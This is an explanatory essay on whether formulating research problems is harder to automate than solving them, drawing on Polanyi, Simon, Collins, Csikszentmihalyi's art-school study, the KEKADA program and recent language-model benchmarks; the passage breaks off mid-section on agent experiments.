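# Is Formulating a Problem Harder to Automate than Solving It?

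## What formulating a problem involves and what the claim compares

Problem formulation is finding, framing and choosing a research question, up to the point where another person could start work on it. Problem solving is answering a question whose terms and test of success are already given. Most research involves both, and many scientists and AI researchers expect machines to take over solving well before they take over formulating. Scientists valued formulation highly before AI existed. In *The Evolution of Physics*, the physicists Einstein and Infeld (1938) wrote that formulating a problem is "often more essential than its solution". They thought a solution may need only mathematical or experimental skill, whereas a new question takes imagination.

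Einstein and Infeld had Galileo in mind. In his *Two New Sciences*, one speaker argues that light travels instantly, because the flash of a distant gun reaches the eye at once and the bang comes later. Another replies that this shows only that sound is slower. A third describes an experiment in which two men with covered lanterns stand far apart. One uncovers his lantern, the other uncovers his own as soon as he sees the light, and the first man times the delay. Over a mile, Galileo would have had to detect an interval of about a hundred-thousandth of a second, which was impossible with his equipment. More than two hundred years later, Fizeau made the measurement on the ground, using a mirror in place of the second man. (Roemer had already worked out a rougher figure from astronomical observation.) Einstein and Infeld credited Galileo with an advance for formulating the problem, even though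 he didn't solve it.

"Formulation" covers at least four kinds of work. They often happen together and in no fixed order, but a person or machine could be good at one and poor at another.

- Noticing is seeing that something is wrong or missing: Oersted found that an electric current pushes a compass needle at right angles to the line between wire and needle, when the forces physicists knew all acted along such lines.
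- Framing is choosing the concepts and variables in which to state the problem (its representation): Galileo turned a dispute about whether light is instantaneous into a question about the delay between two lanterns.
- Generating is producing candidate questions: once Huygens had proposed that light is a wave, physicists could ask whether it bends around a small enough obstacle.
- Selecting is judging which candidates deserve the effort: an astronomer with ten nights on a telescope and thirty things to look at has to drop most of them.

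Researchers often call skill at selecting problems "research taste". Framing problems can be a project in its own right. For example, some AI safety researchers use the term "deconfusion" for work that aims to replace muddled ideas with concepts clear enough to state problems in.

### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, distinguished well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. As Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) explain in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, a well-structured problem has a clear goal, known methods and an unambiguous criterion of success. Solving a system of equations is an example. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these at the start, so somebody has to work out what the problem is before anybody can try to solve it.

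The question "how do galaxies evolve?" is an example of an ill-structured problem. Astronomers know the forces that govern galaxies and can run simulations that reproduce what telescopes record. But a simulation that matches the sky may still leave them unsure which features matter and why, and they have no agreed test for whether they have understood how galaxies evolve.

Much of formulation consists of turning ill-structured problems into well-structured ones. Once Galileo had proposed timing light between two lanterns, anyone with a good enough clock knew how to measure its speed. The difference between the two kinds of problem is one of degree. The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi placed problems on a line from "presented" to "discovered", according to how much of the problem is clear at the outset, how much of the method is known, and how much people agree on what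 a good solution would be. They then tried to measure what people do at the "discovered" end.

### Measuring problem finding in an art school

Getzels had argued, from anecdotes about scientists' lives, that creative people stand out less for solving problems than for seeing new ones. Csikszentmihalyi, then writing his doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago, wanted to watch people find new problems. He chose art because an observer can follow a drawing from the blank sheet onwards. They described the project in a 1976 book, *The Creative Vision*, and the core experiment in a 1971 paper, which Csikszentmihalyi (2014) reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity*.

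The subjects were 31 male students in their third or fourth year at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. Each came alone to a studio where 27 objects lay on a table, including a bunch of grapes, a velvet hat and a gearshift. He picked whatever he liked, arranged it on a second table and made a drawing, with no time limit. An observer took notes and photographs. Most said afterwards that the conditions differed little from their usual working conditions.

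Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels scored each student's behaviour in two stages. Before the drawing began, they measured discovery during problem formulation by how many objects he handled, how unusual his choices were compared with other students', and how closely he explored the objects. A student who just carried objects across the room scored low on exploration, and one who looked through the prism or folded the hat into new shapes scored high. During the drawing, they recorded how late its final structure appeared, whether he changed materials or rearranged the objects, and how far the picture departed from the arrangement in front of him. Five artists and art critics, who did not know the students' identities, then rated the drawings for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value.

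The correlations below run from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one).

| Discovery behaviour | Originality | Overall value | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before drawing (formulation) | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| While drawing (solution) | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The craftsmanship column matters most for separating the two skills, because craftsmanship is the study's closest measure of skill at solving. Neither of its correlations was statistically significant. What students did before they started drawing was clearly related to how original the result looked, but at most weakly related to how well they executed it. When the researchers held the other two ratings constant, the correlation between formulation behaviour and originality rose to 0.67.

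That last figure should be treated with caution. The critics' ratings of originality and overall value correlated at 0.90, so holding one constant leaves very little of the other to explain. The same calculation produced a correlation of −0.50 between formulation behaviour and overall value, which the researchers thought might be mostly rater error. The critics also agreed little on originality. Agreement between individual critics was 0.31, and reliability reached 0.69 only when all five critics' ratings were pooled.

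Among the separate measures, how late the final structure appeared had almost no correlation with originality (0.08). The strongest correlation with originality (0.61) was for changes students made to the picture's structure and content while drawing it. Some of the formulating therefore happened during the solving, so original work may not divide neatly into a question that a person finishes and an answer that a machine then produces.

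Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* reports that the researchers tracked down 27 of the 31 students five years after graduation, and that those who had worked in a problem-finding way were far more successful as artists. Of the 11 students who had shown the least problem finding, eight had left art altogether. The sample is small, but the follow-up covers careers rather than one afternoon's drawing.

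A later follow-up of the wider group, 18 years after graduation, made Csikszentmihalyi doubt that individual skill was enough to explain success. Some of the most gifted students had gone into real estate or house remodelling. The women had scored higher than the men on the creativity tests and had impressed their teachers more, yet none was known professionally as an artist, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. He concluded that creativity depends partly on the judgment of a "field", the small group of experts who decide what is new and valuable. This matters for selecting in particular, because if a good question is partly one that the right people come to value, a machine trained on their judgments is also trained on their blind spots.

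Whether the drawing results carry over to science is still unknown. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels raised the question and said that their data could not answer it. They also warned against concluding that handling more objects *causes* originality. Still, they showed that an observer can score how someone finds a problem separately from how they execute its solution, and that the two scores can diverge.

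### How the machines learn

Most of the machines in question today are language models. Developers train them on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists summarising literature, debugging code and proposing experiments among their scientific uses. An agent is a language model connected to search engines, software or laboratory equipment so that it can work through a long task in steps.

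Predicting text is a form of imitation. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on where the scores come from.

In the convenient case, the score comes from an automatic check. A unit test runs a piece of code and compares its output with the correct output, and a proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward. The check is fast and takes little computation, so a developer can run it millions of times, although a faulty test will reward faulty work.

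Where no automatic check exists, developers can ask people to judge the model's outputs, for example by choosing the better of two answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the score. This extends reinforcement learning to essays, advice and, in principle, research questions. But the score measures what the judges would probably like, which can differ from what is good.

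A well-structured problem comes with a test of success, so verifiable rewards suit it. This is one reason to expect machines to improve faster at solving problems than at formulating them, though it does not mean that formulation is harder in every sense.

### Four meanings of "harder to automate"

One meaning of the claim is that, at a given date, machines fall further short of the best human formulators than of the best human solvers. King, who has spent decades building machines that do science, wrote in August 2026 that people remain better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". Ting and colleagues say that language models have become reliable at derivations, code and competition problems, while experienced researchers report that AI often falls short at finding problems. These are informed opinions rather than measurements. King also points out that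 people generally supply the problem, the representation and the measure of success for predictive systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This describes the present division of labour and does not show that such systems are bad at choosing problems, since nobody has asked them to choose.

"Harder" can also mean that the training signal is scarcer. A developer training a model to prove theorems can have a proof checker score every attempt, but no comparable program scores whether a question is worth asking. A model may still perform well without such a signal. Language models learned to write fluent prose mostly by imitation, with no automatic test for good prose, and they might learn to pose questions by imitating the millions in the scientific literature that somebody thought worth asking.

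Formulating and solving can also be compared by how much work a user must do to check a particular output, however the model produced it. This is easy to confuse with the training signal, which concerns how the model improves. Researchers may have to spend years pursuing a proposed question to learn whether it was a good one. The philosopher C. S. Peirce, whom Ting and colleagues quote, thought testing hypotheses so expensive that economy would override every other consideration in choosing among them. But solutions are not always easier to check. A reader of Galileo could see from the page that the lantern method made sense, but more than two centuries passed before Fizeau made it work on the ground. If machines make it easier to try a question out, they also make its formulation easier to check. Ting and colleagues see the attraction of this, but they worry that scientists will drift towards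 whatever AI makes easy.

The remaining meaning of "harder to automate" is "automated later", and whether this is true of formulation depends on what counts as automating it. In King's history, a program called the Logic Theorist was proving theorems by 1957, and Douglas Lenat's program AM, which generated mathematical concepts and conjectures, dates from 1977. Judged by first demonstrations, formulation was automated about twenty years after solving. King regards how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify as an unresolved challenge, so by a stricter standard part of formulation has not been automated at all. Formulation could be automated even later in practice for reasons unrelated to ability. For example, a laboratory's members might keep choosing the questions themselves because they want to decide what they work on.

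The claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another. Suppose a language model writes a hundred research questions in a minute, and a panel of experts rates them as highly as questions from their own colleagues. The claim would be false about performance, at least for generating questions. It could still be true about checking, because neither the panel nor the model could identify which of the hundred would be worth a year's work.

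A fair comparison also has to stay within one field and one level of expertise. Measuring the speed of light is harder than writing a new school algebra exercise, but that does not show that solving problems is harder than formulating them. It is also necessary to specify which part of formulation is being compared, since a machine that generates good questions may still be poor at noticing when a result does not fit.

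## Tacit judgement, and the reply that formulation is also search

Philosophers disagreed about whether discovery follows a method long before anyone built a machine to make discoveries. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discovery, logic of* (1998), Bacon, Descartes and Newton all claimed to have step-by-step procedures for generating new truths, and using the right procedure was also their main way of justifying a result. In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery", in which somebody has an idea, from the "context of justification", in which people assess it. Those who adopted the distinction thought philosophers should study only justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, they took philosophy to be about norms and assumed no norms could regulate a leap of insight.

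Karl Popper took the same view of how scientists come up with theories. He thought this was a matter for psychology, not logic. In *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973), Herbert Simon found it remarkable that Popper disowned the subject named in the title of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* less than a tenth of the way through the book.

Popper's exclusion implies little about machines. He denied that any rules lead from the evidence to the right theory, but a machine could do without such rules by making many guesses and testing them, which is roughly how Popper thought science works. The conclusion that machines cannot formulate problems requires a further argument, and the best-known candidate comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher.

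### Polanyi's argument from the *Meno*

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates and Meno try to define virtue and fail. Meno then asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. Someone who already knows the answer has nothing to look for, and someone who doesn't know it won't recognise it when they find it. Fordham University's *Meno's Paradox* gives the example of someone who has no idea what a chiliagon is, and so cannot tell whether it has a thousand angles or a thousand and one. Plato's solution was that learning is remembering what the soul knew before birth.

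Polanyi (1966), in *The Tacit Dimension*, applied the paradox to research. His argument has five steps:

1. Research starts from a problem, and it can succeed only if the problem is a good one.
2. To see a problem is to have an inkling of something hidden, namely that facts nobody has yet connected belong together.
3. If people could state everything they know, nobody could see a problem. A researcher who could state what was hidden would have no problem left, and one who could not would have nothing to look for.
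4. Researchers do see problems, and they go on to solve them.
5. Therefore people know "things, and important things, that we cannot tell".

Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he observed that a person can ride a bicycle with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance.

Polanyi also defined a problem as good if the researcher's inkling turns out to be true, and original if nobody else can see what the researcher sees. Whether a problem is good therefore depends on facts that nobody has yet established. The researcher has only a feeling of being on to something, though Polanyi believed that such feelings could guide people reliably.

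The five steps do not mention machines. A conclusion about machines requires a further premise, that a machine can know only what somebody can state. This was a natural assumption when programmers wrote every rule a computer followed, but it needs its own defence.

Even with that premise, the argument gives no reason to think formulating is harder to automate than solving. In a passage quoted by Mars Hill Audio, an audio magazine, Polanyi wrote that solving a mathematical problem depends "at every stage" on the same ability that lets a student see the problem in the first place. If so, a machine without tacit knowledge should be bad at both. But language models already solve many mathematical problems reliably, so either solving those problems doesn't require tacit knowledge or machines can acquire something that serves the same purpose. Using Polanyi's argument to separate the two skills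 would require finding a difference between them that he did not accept.

### A generator and a test

Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that one can escape the paradox without appealing to tacit knowledge. Simon (1976), in *Discussion*, agreed. He said the mistake was the premise that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem, and he described conditions under which that premise is false. He argued that you can look for something unknown if you have a way to produce candidates (a generator) and a way to check them (a test).

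Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it or found a counterexample. A mathematician looking for a counterexample can still specify exactly what she is looking for, which is an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. She can therefore start the search without any inkling of the answer. She can test the even numbers in order, trying the pairs of smaller primes for each, though the search may never end.

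This refutes step 3 as Polanyi stated it, because someone can know a description without knowing what satisfies it. But Goldbach's conjecture is already well-structured and comes with its own test, whereas Polanyi asked how anyone sees a good problem in the first place. To answer that question in the same way, Simon would need a generator of problems and a test for good ones. A generator is easy to imagine, but the test is difficult because, on Polanyi's definition, a problem's quality depends on what later research finds.

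Polanyi could also object that a generator may produce far too many candidates to check, so the skill lies in knowing where to look. Simon answered that searchers can use heuristics, rules of thumb for trying promising candidates first. Suppose someone has to find the pattern in 2, 7, 4, 7, 6, 7. They could try every possible formula, but it is much faster to start by looking for numbers that repeat and numbers that rise by a fixed step. In *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?*, Simon argued that people can judge methods of discovery by how efficiently they find patterns, whether or not the patterns continue in new data. Discovery then has a logic in the modest sense that some ways of searching are better than others, although none guarantees success.

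### Problems that gain structure along the way

A critic could accept all this and still say that search begins only after somebody has set the problem up. Simon (1973) took up this objection in another paper from the same year, *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, which lists six conditions that a fully well-structured problem would meet. They include a test of success that a machine could apply, a way of representing every state the solver might consider, and a requirement that the work take only a practicable amount of computation. Even chess doesn't meet all six, because no player can compute the best move, though one exists in principle. A chess program has to use an approximate score instead, and the opponent's replies keep changing the problem it faces.

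Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. The client supplies a few needs and a budget. No test exists for the finished design, and nobody could list all the materials and shapes the architect might consider. But thinking about a house reminds the architect that it needs utilities, and utilities bring to mind the heating system. By then the architect faces an ordinary engineering problem, which is to keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is −5 outside, given how fast the walls lose heat.

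In Simon's account, work on an ill-structured problem alternates between two processes. A problem solver works on a small, well-structured problem. A recognition process then picks out familiar features of the situation and retrieves related requirements and options from memory, which change the problem. At any moment the task looks well-structured, though the whole project does not. Simon concluded that machines needed no new kind of process to handle ill-structured problems. They mainly lacked a very large memory that could supply the right information at the right time. Language models now have something like one. A model asked to plan a house will bring up heating, although nobody wrote a rule linking the two.

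Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell had rejected the idea that all the real problem solving happens in structuring the problem, because then a person who faced several similar tasks would find only the first of them a problem. But Simon granted that people spend much of their effort structuring problems and only a fraction of it solving them afterwards.

The architect example works partly because builders learned long ago that houses need heating. When a problem requires a concept nobody has formed yet, memory cannot supply it. Simon acknowledged a related difficulty, that a system fits new information into the formats it already has, which tends to preserve existing formulations. His account therefore explains framing problems with familiar concepts better than it explains inventing new concepts.

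In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) also described how he had found a problem himself. As a student in 1935, he studied how officials in Milwaukee divided money between maintaining playgrounds and paying the people who led activities there. Economics had taught him that they should balance the two so that the next dollar would do equal good in either place. He saw nobody reasoning this way and, on reflection, could not see how they could, since nobody knew how to weigh better leaders against more attractive playgrounds. This led him to ask how people decide when they cannot do what economic theory requires, a question he worked on for the next 52 years.

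"Nothing mystical. Nothing magical," he wrote. His training had led him to expect one thing, he saw another, and the surprise gave him a problem. He thought a program could do the same, though he admitted that he and his colleagues had not worked out which heuristics it would need. The story also doesn't explain how he recognized that this mismatch was worth pursuing. A student who compares economic theory with a city government will find many mismatches, and most of them will not support a career.

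### Constraints and a demand

The philosopher Thomas Nickles brought formulating and solving closer together. In *Scientific Problems and Constraints*, he asked how far a problem is just the set of constraints on its solution. In a 1981 paper, *What Is a Problem That We May Solve It?*, he answered that a problem consists of the constraints plus a demand to find something that satisfies them. This gives another way out of Meno's paradox, because the constraints describe the solution before anyone has it.

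Nickles's case was blackbody radiation, the light and heat inside a closed, evenly heated cavity. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff argued that its spectrum depends only on temperature and not on what the walls are made of, so there must be a single formula to find. Over the next forty years physicists established how the total energy grows with temperature and how the peak of the spectrum shifts. In 1900 new measurements at long wavelengths ruled out the leading formula, and Max Planck found one that fitted. Each of these results partly solved the problem and also made it more precise, so it would be hard to pick a date on which physicists stopped formulating the problem and started solving it.

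A person can also impose constraints without realising it. *Perception of Problem Constraints* describes formulation as adjusting constraints, and notes that past experience can lead someone to see the wrong ones. Physicists before Planck had assumed that energy could take any value, and few would have thought to list this among the constraints. Planck divided energy into finite portions when he derived his formula. Polanyi's point about unstated knowledge applies here in a different form, because an assumption that nobody has stated is hard to question.

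Nickles's definition leaves open where the demand comes from. For most of AI's history, it came from the programmer. *The Problem with Problems* (Cox, 2020) gives the standard definition of a planning problem as 𝒫 = (Σ, s₀, g), where Σ contains the possible states, the available actions and the result of each action, s₀ is the starting state, and g is the goal. A solution is a sequence of actions leading from s₀ to g.

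Cox objects that this definition never specifies what is wrong with s₀. A program told to put block A on block B will do it without representing why anyone would want it done. If the blocks form a house and the program has to put on a roof to keep the rain out, the goal has a reason, and the program could use that reason to set new goals when circumstances change. Cox wanted a system to use its expectations, observations, background knowledge and history to explain what was wrong, set a new goal and make a plan. He wrote in 2020 that no existing system could fully do this. Current language models can write an explanation, a goal and a plan on request, so the open question is how good their explanations and goals are.

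### From "cannot be stated" to "cannot be learned"

For many skills, a machine can know more than anybody can state. In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi gave a rule for staying upright on a bicycle: steer into a curve whose sharpness is proportional to the angle of imbalance divided by the square of the speed. He pointed out that knowing this rule does not teach anyone to ride. People learn by wobbling and correcting, and a machine can learn from practice too.

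People cannot fully describe how they recognise a friend, yet image-recognition systems have learned to identify faces from labelled photographs. Such a system stores what it learns in millions of numerical settings, which its designers usually cannot translate into rules either, so its ability is also tacit in Polanyi's sense.

Some people reply that this is "mere" pattern matching and will fail in unfamiliar cases. Lupyan (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, argues that this intuition underestimates what pattern matching can do. His main evidence is that language models can make sense of passages filled with nonsense words, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". This evidence concerns interpreting language and does not establish that a model can tell a fruitful research question from a dull one. But it weakens the claim that learned patterns are useful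 only when new cases closely resemble the training data.

Learning does need feedback, though. A cyclist who leans too far gets feedback within a second, while a researcher who picks a poor problem may wait years for it. The better arguments for tacit judgement therefore concern what experience and examples a learner would need, and whether a machine can get them.

### Knowledge from taking part in a community

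In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge that Polanyi had grouped together. He called knowledge "relational" when people could state it but don't, perhaps because it is secret or because they don't realise that others lack it. He called the bodily skill of balancing on a bicycle "somatic", and saw no barrier in principle to building a machine that balances. Riding in traffic also requires knowing conventions about eye contact and giving way, which vary between countries and change over time. Collins called this kind of knowledge "collective". He held that people acquire it only by taking part in a society, and that nobody knew how to make a machine take part in the necessary way.

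His early fieldwork shows why this could matter in science. In the 1970s he studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser, and he found none that had succeeded using written sources alone. The successful groups had been in contact with people who had already built one.

The argument applies to choosing questions as well as to building equipment. Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. One of them, Joseph Weber, published a paper in 1996 that claimed new evidence for his detections. It looked like an ordinary physics paper, but specialists had stopped taking his claims seriously years before. Someone who knew the field only from its journals might have proposed a follow-up study, without the conversations with physicists that would have shown it wasn't worth doing. Downes (1990) makes a similar objection to Simon in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models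 of Scientific Discovery*, arguing that his account disregards the social side of discovery.

One reply draws on Collins's own distinction between the ability to contribute to a field and "interactional expertise", the ability to talk about it as its members do. In a test reported in 2006, Collins, who had never done gravitational-wave physics, answered the same technical questions as a physicist in the field. Nine researchers in the field then tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven could not decide and two picked Collins's. If immersion in a community's talk is enough to give such answers, a machine with access to the talk might acquire much of the field's tacit judgement without a body or a laboratory. The test did not, however, require Collins to choose a research project.

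Language models are a more serious problem for the theory. Collins treated fluency in a natural language as a central case of collective knowledge, and in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) he argued that no computer would achieve it without being embedded in human society. Models have since become fluent by training on text. Collins could answer that their fluency comes from the people who wrote the text, and that it will go out of date unless developers keep supplying more. That may be right, but it turns a barrier in principle into a need for fresh data. A model that reads a laboratory's messages and receives its members' corrections has some of that data. It may still miss what people say only in person, and researchers could test whether this affects its judgement.

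### The questions nobody wrote down

The other argument is that the scientific literature rarely records how researchers choose their questions. A researcher may consider thirty questions, spend a week on five and publish on one. Readers seldom see the other 29 or the reasons for dropping them. A model trained on published papers therefore has many examples of questions that somebody thought worth pursuing, but few of researchers choosing between questions. It could learn to write questions that sound like published ones without learning how a good researcher decides which to pursue.

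Even successful discoveries can leave patchy records. Simon described how he explained a regularity in word counts. In a typical book, about half of the different words occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth occur three times. These fractions fit the formula f(i) = 1/(i(i + 1)), where f(i) is the fraction of different words that occur i times. Simon found the formula in 1954 and then looked for a process that would produce it. He had perhaps known about the data since 1936, but he could not remember whether he had thought hard about them at first. Simon believed that discovery was ordinary problem solving and had every reason to document the steps, but with no notes and a sketchy memory, he could recover only some of them. He had less reason to write about regularities that had fascinated him but led nowhere.

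The record leaves out many rejected questions, but a model can still learn from what it contains. Published questions vary greatly in quality, and training on citations uses the contrast between influential papers and the many that attract almost no interest. Some rejected questions are also recorded, because funding agencies keep unsuccessful proposals and some machine-learning conferences publish reviews of papers they turn down. Developers can create new records too, by asking a model for a hundred questions and paying experts to reject most of them and explain why.

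These records are imperfect substitutes. Before a proposal reaches a funding panel, its author has discarded most alternatives. A panel may turn down a good question because the budget is too high or the method is weak. Experts who reject a machine's questions may be catching mistakes that no competent researcher would make, which teaches the model little about choosing between two reasonable projects.

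Even better records usually wouldn't show what a dropped question would have led to, and human researchers lack that information too. A supervisor who talks a student out of a project rarely learns whether her advice was right. She develops her taste from the projects that went ahead, as a model would. Unlike the model, she also remembers some of the projects she discarded and why, but a laboratory could start writing those reasons down.

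## Noticing that something does not fit

Many research problems begin with a surprise, as Simon's did in Milwaukee. A researcher expects something, observes a result that conflicts with it (an anomaly), and decides not to dismiss the conflict as a mistake. A person or a machine can fail at any of these steps. A researcher with no particular expectation can't be surprised, and even a surprised one may blame the equipment and move on.

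Simon wrote in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* that there is "no surprise without expectations, and no expectations without knowledge." One of his examples was Alexander Fleming, who saw that a mould at the edge of a dish had destroyed the bacteria near it. Someone who didn't know how bacteria normally grow would not have found this surprising.

### Seeing the mismatch

Knowledge can also make it harder to notice that something does not fit. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards, one at a time. Between one and four of the cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second. After every flash the student reported what they had seen, and the researchers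 counted a card as recognised after two correct reports in a row.

On average, students needed 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still failed on about a tenth of the trick cards after a full second.

All but one of the students mistook a trick card for an ordinary one at least once, such as by calling a red six of spades the six of hearts. One called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times. Half the students saw the red spades and clubs as a compromise between the two colors, such as purple cards or black cards in red light. Some felt that something was wrong before they knew what it was. Six said the symbols were pointing the wrong way, as they would have been for the suit the students thought they saw, and four of them went on to identify the card.

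Experience helped only if it included trick cards. A trick card took 360 milliseconds to recognise if it came first, 230 if the student had already met one, and 84 after two or three. Practice on normal cards made no significant difference. (These times don't average out to 114, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures.)

Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist seeing what they don't expect. This interpretation is less secure than the delay itself. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *On the Perception of Incongruity*, lists one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011. The replication had a mixed outcome, and its findings did not fit the idea of resistance. People may simply take longer to identify unfamiliar cards.

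Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, calls the relevant skill "noticing confusion". His 2007 essay *Your Strength as a Rationalist* describes a story he read in an online chat room, in which a man with chest pains called an ambulance and the paramedics told him it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky believed that paramedics always took such patients to hospital. The story felt slightly forced, but he assumed the paramedics must have been very sure. The man had made it up. Yudkowsky concluded that he should have treated the forced feeling as evidence that either the story or his beliefs were wrong, and that a person who can explain every outcome equally well knows nothing. Language models are at particular risk of explaining away such evidence, because they can write a plausible explanation for almost any result.

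### Deciding that it is not a mistake

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that discovery begins when scientists notice that nature does not behave as their accepted theory predicts. But he also thought they are usually right to carry on anyway, because no theory fits all the data and a scientist who stopped to examine every anomaly would get little done.

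Kuhn's astronomical examples show how hard the decision can be. For about sixty years after Newton, the calculated motion of the moon's perigee (the point in its orbit closest to Earth) was only half of what astronomers observed. Some people proposed changing the law of gravitation, but in 1750 Clairaut showed that the mathematics was wrong, not the law. Astronomers later found a much smaller discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but explaining that one required a new theory, general relativity.

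Scientists face this decision constantly. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on molecular biology lab meetings and recorded how the scientists discussed their data. More than half of their results were unexpected. The scientists usually blamed the method first and repeated the experiment, perhaps with a change to the procedure. They became much more willing to revise their theories when the result kept coming back.

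Good researchers therefore don't take every anomaly seriously. A fair test of a machine should count false alarms as well as misses, though most of the tests below mainly measure misses.

### A program built around surprise

In 1988 Deepak Kulkarni and Simon described KEKADA, a program that used surprises to decide what to investigate. Their main case was Hans Krebs and his student Kurt Henseleit's 1932 discovery of how the liver makes urea. According to ChemistryViews, the body can't store surplus amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, so it breaks them down. This releases toxic ammonia, which the liver turns into urea. Krebs added various substances to slices of liver and was surprised by how much urea appeared when he combined ammonia with a little of the amino acid ornithine.

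Kulkarni and Simon (1990), in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, set out the program's cycle:

1. The user gives the program a surprising result, along with what it should have expected.
2. Rules propose hypotheses about the surprise, and the program picks one according to a priority scheme.
3. Other rules propose experiments, and the program sets an expected range for each result. For ornithine and ammonia on liver slices, it might expect urea at a rate between 2 and 10 units.
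4. The user types in the result. If it falls within the range, the program adjusts its confidence in the hypothesis and continues. If the rate is 20, the program registers a surprise, drops its earlier goals and returns to step 2 with the new result.

The hypotheses came from a small set of strategies for investigating surprises. KEKADA could try to make the effect larger, leave out ingredients one at a time, or test whether similar substances behaved the same way. To test whether ornithine was a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, it could add very little ornithine and check whether a lot of urea appeared.

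KEKADA eventually reached Krebs's answer, a cycle. Ornithine combines with ammonia and carbon dioxide to make citrulline. Citrulline combines with more ammonia to make arginine, and arginine breaks down into urea and ornithine, which can start the cycle again.

In a run based on Krebs's work from 1933, one surprise led to another. The user entered the finding that ornithine produced ammonia in kidney tissue. KEKADA tried to magnify the effect and failed, so it tested other amino acids. Once four of them had produced ammonia, it treated the effect as general and predicted that glutamic acid would behave the same way. But glutamic acid produced less of one product than predicted. KEKADA then added arsenite, which blocks certain reactions, and predicted that the output of ammonia would stay the same, but it rose. The program investigated this new surprise and, after one wrong hypothesis, found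 that glutamic acid combines with ammonia to make glutamine. Before Krebs, biochemists did not know that glutamine played any role in metabolism.

The user supplied only the first of these surprises, and KEKADA detected the other two itself. But Kulkarni and Simon had supplied a great deal else by hand:

- the background chemistry, including which substances belonged to which class
- three reactions that biochemists had already proposed as explanations
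- the rules for setting expectations
- 43 heuristics, of which 28 were general and 15 belonged to a particular field
- the result of every experiment.

They had also taken the program's strategies from records of how scientists worked, so they knew these methods had succeeded before. But none of the heuristics was specific to a single problem, and the program used 31 of the 43 on more than one task. It also rediscovered electromagnetic induction and the structure of alcohol.

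KEKADA's expectations were ranges in the same units as the results, so it could detect a surprise by comparing the two. Somebody else had already decided that the rate of urea production was worth recording. KEKADA also had no step for doubting a measurement. In one of Dunbar's laboratories, where most results were unexpected, a program that stopped its other work to investigate every surprise could have spent much of its time on contaminated samples. Historians later built another simulation of the urea discovery from Krebs's and Henseleit's complete notebooks. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *urea cycle* lists how mistakes were identified and corrected among the questions that this simulation helped them study. Kulkarni and Simon themselves said that KEKADA would not make a good experimental scientist in its existing form.

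### Flawed and incomplete questions

Language models learn from text what is normal, so no one has to type in an expected range. The simplest way to test whether they notice mismatches is to give them a flawed question.

*QuestBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify the question that would supply the one necessary fact missing from a problem. The table shows how often four models chose the right question when given no examples.

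| Model | School maths in words | School maths as equations | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91% | 98% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 85% | 97% | 37% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 95% | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 97% | 27% | 24% |

The models did well on school maths, where a reader can often find the gap by checking which quantity has no value. In logic and planning, finding the gap means working out which of many unknown facts would determine the answer. The models often chose the wrong question to ask, even for problems they could solve when nothing was missing. This is direct evidence that skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee skill at noticing what they lack. All of these models are now old, so their scores can't show how far the two skills differ today.

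Models also have trouble with false premises. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered competition theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best but still accepted the false statement 29% of the time.

### Agents that collect conflicting data

In research, an agent has to notice when its own results contradict its assumptions, rather than find a flaw that someone has planted in the question. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of agents in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b. In one simulated laboratory, the agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a liquid by adding reagents, heating it and looking for colour changes.

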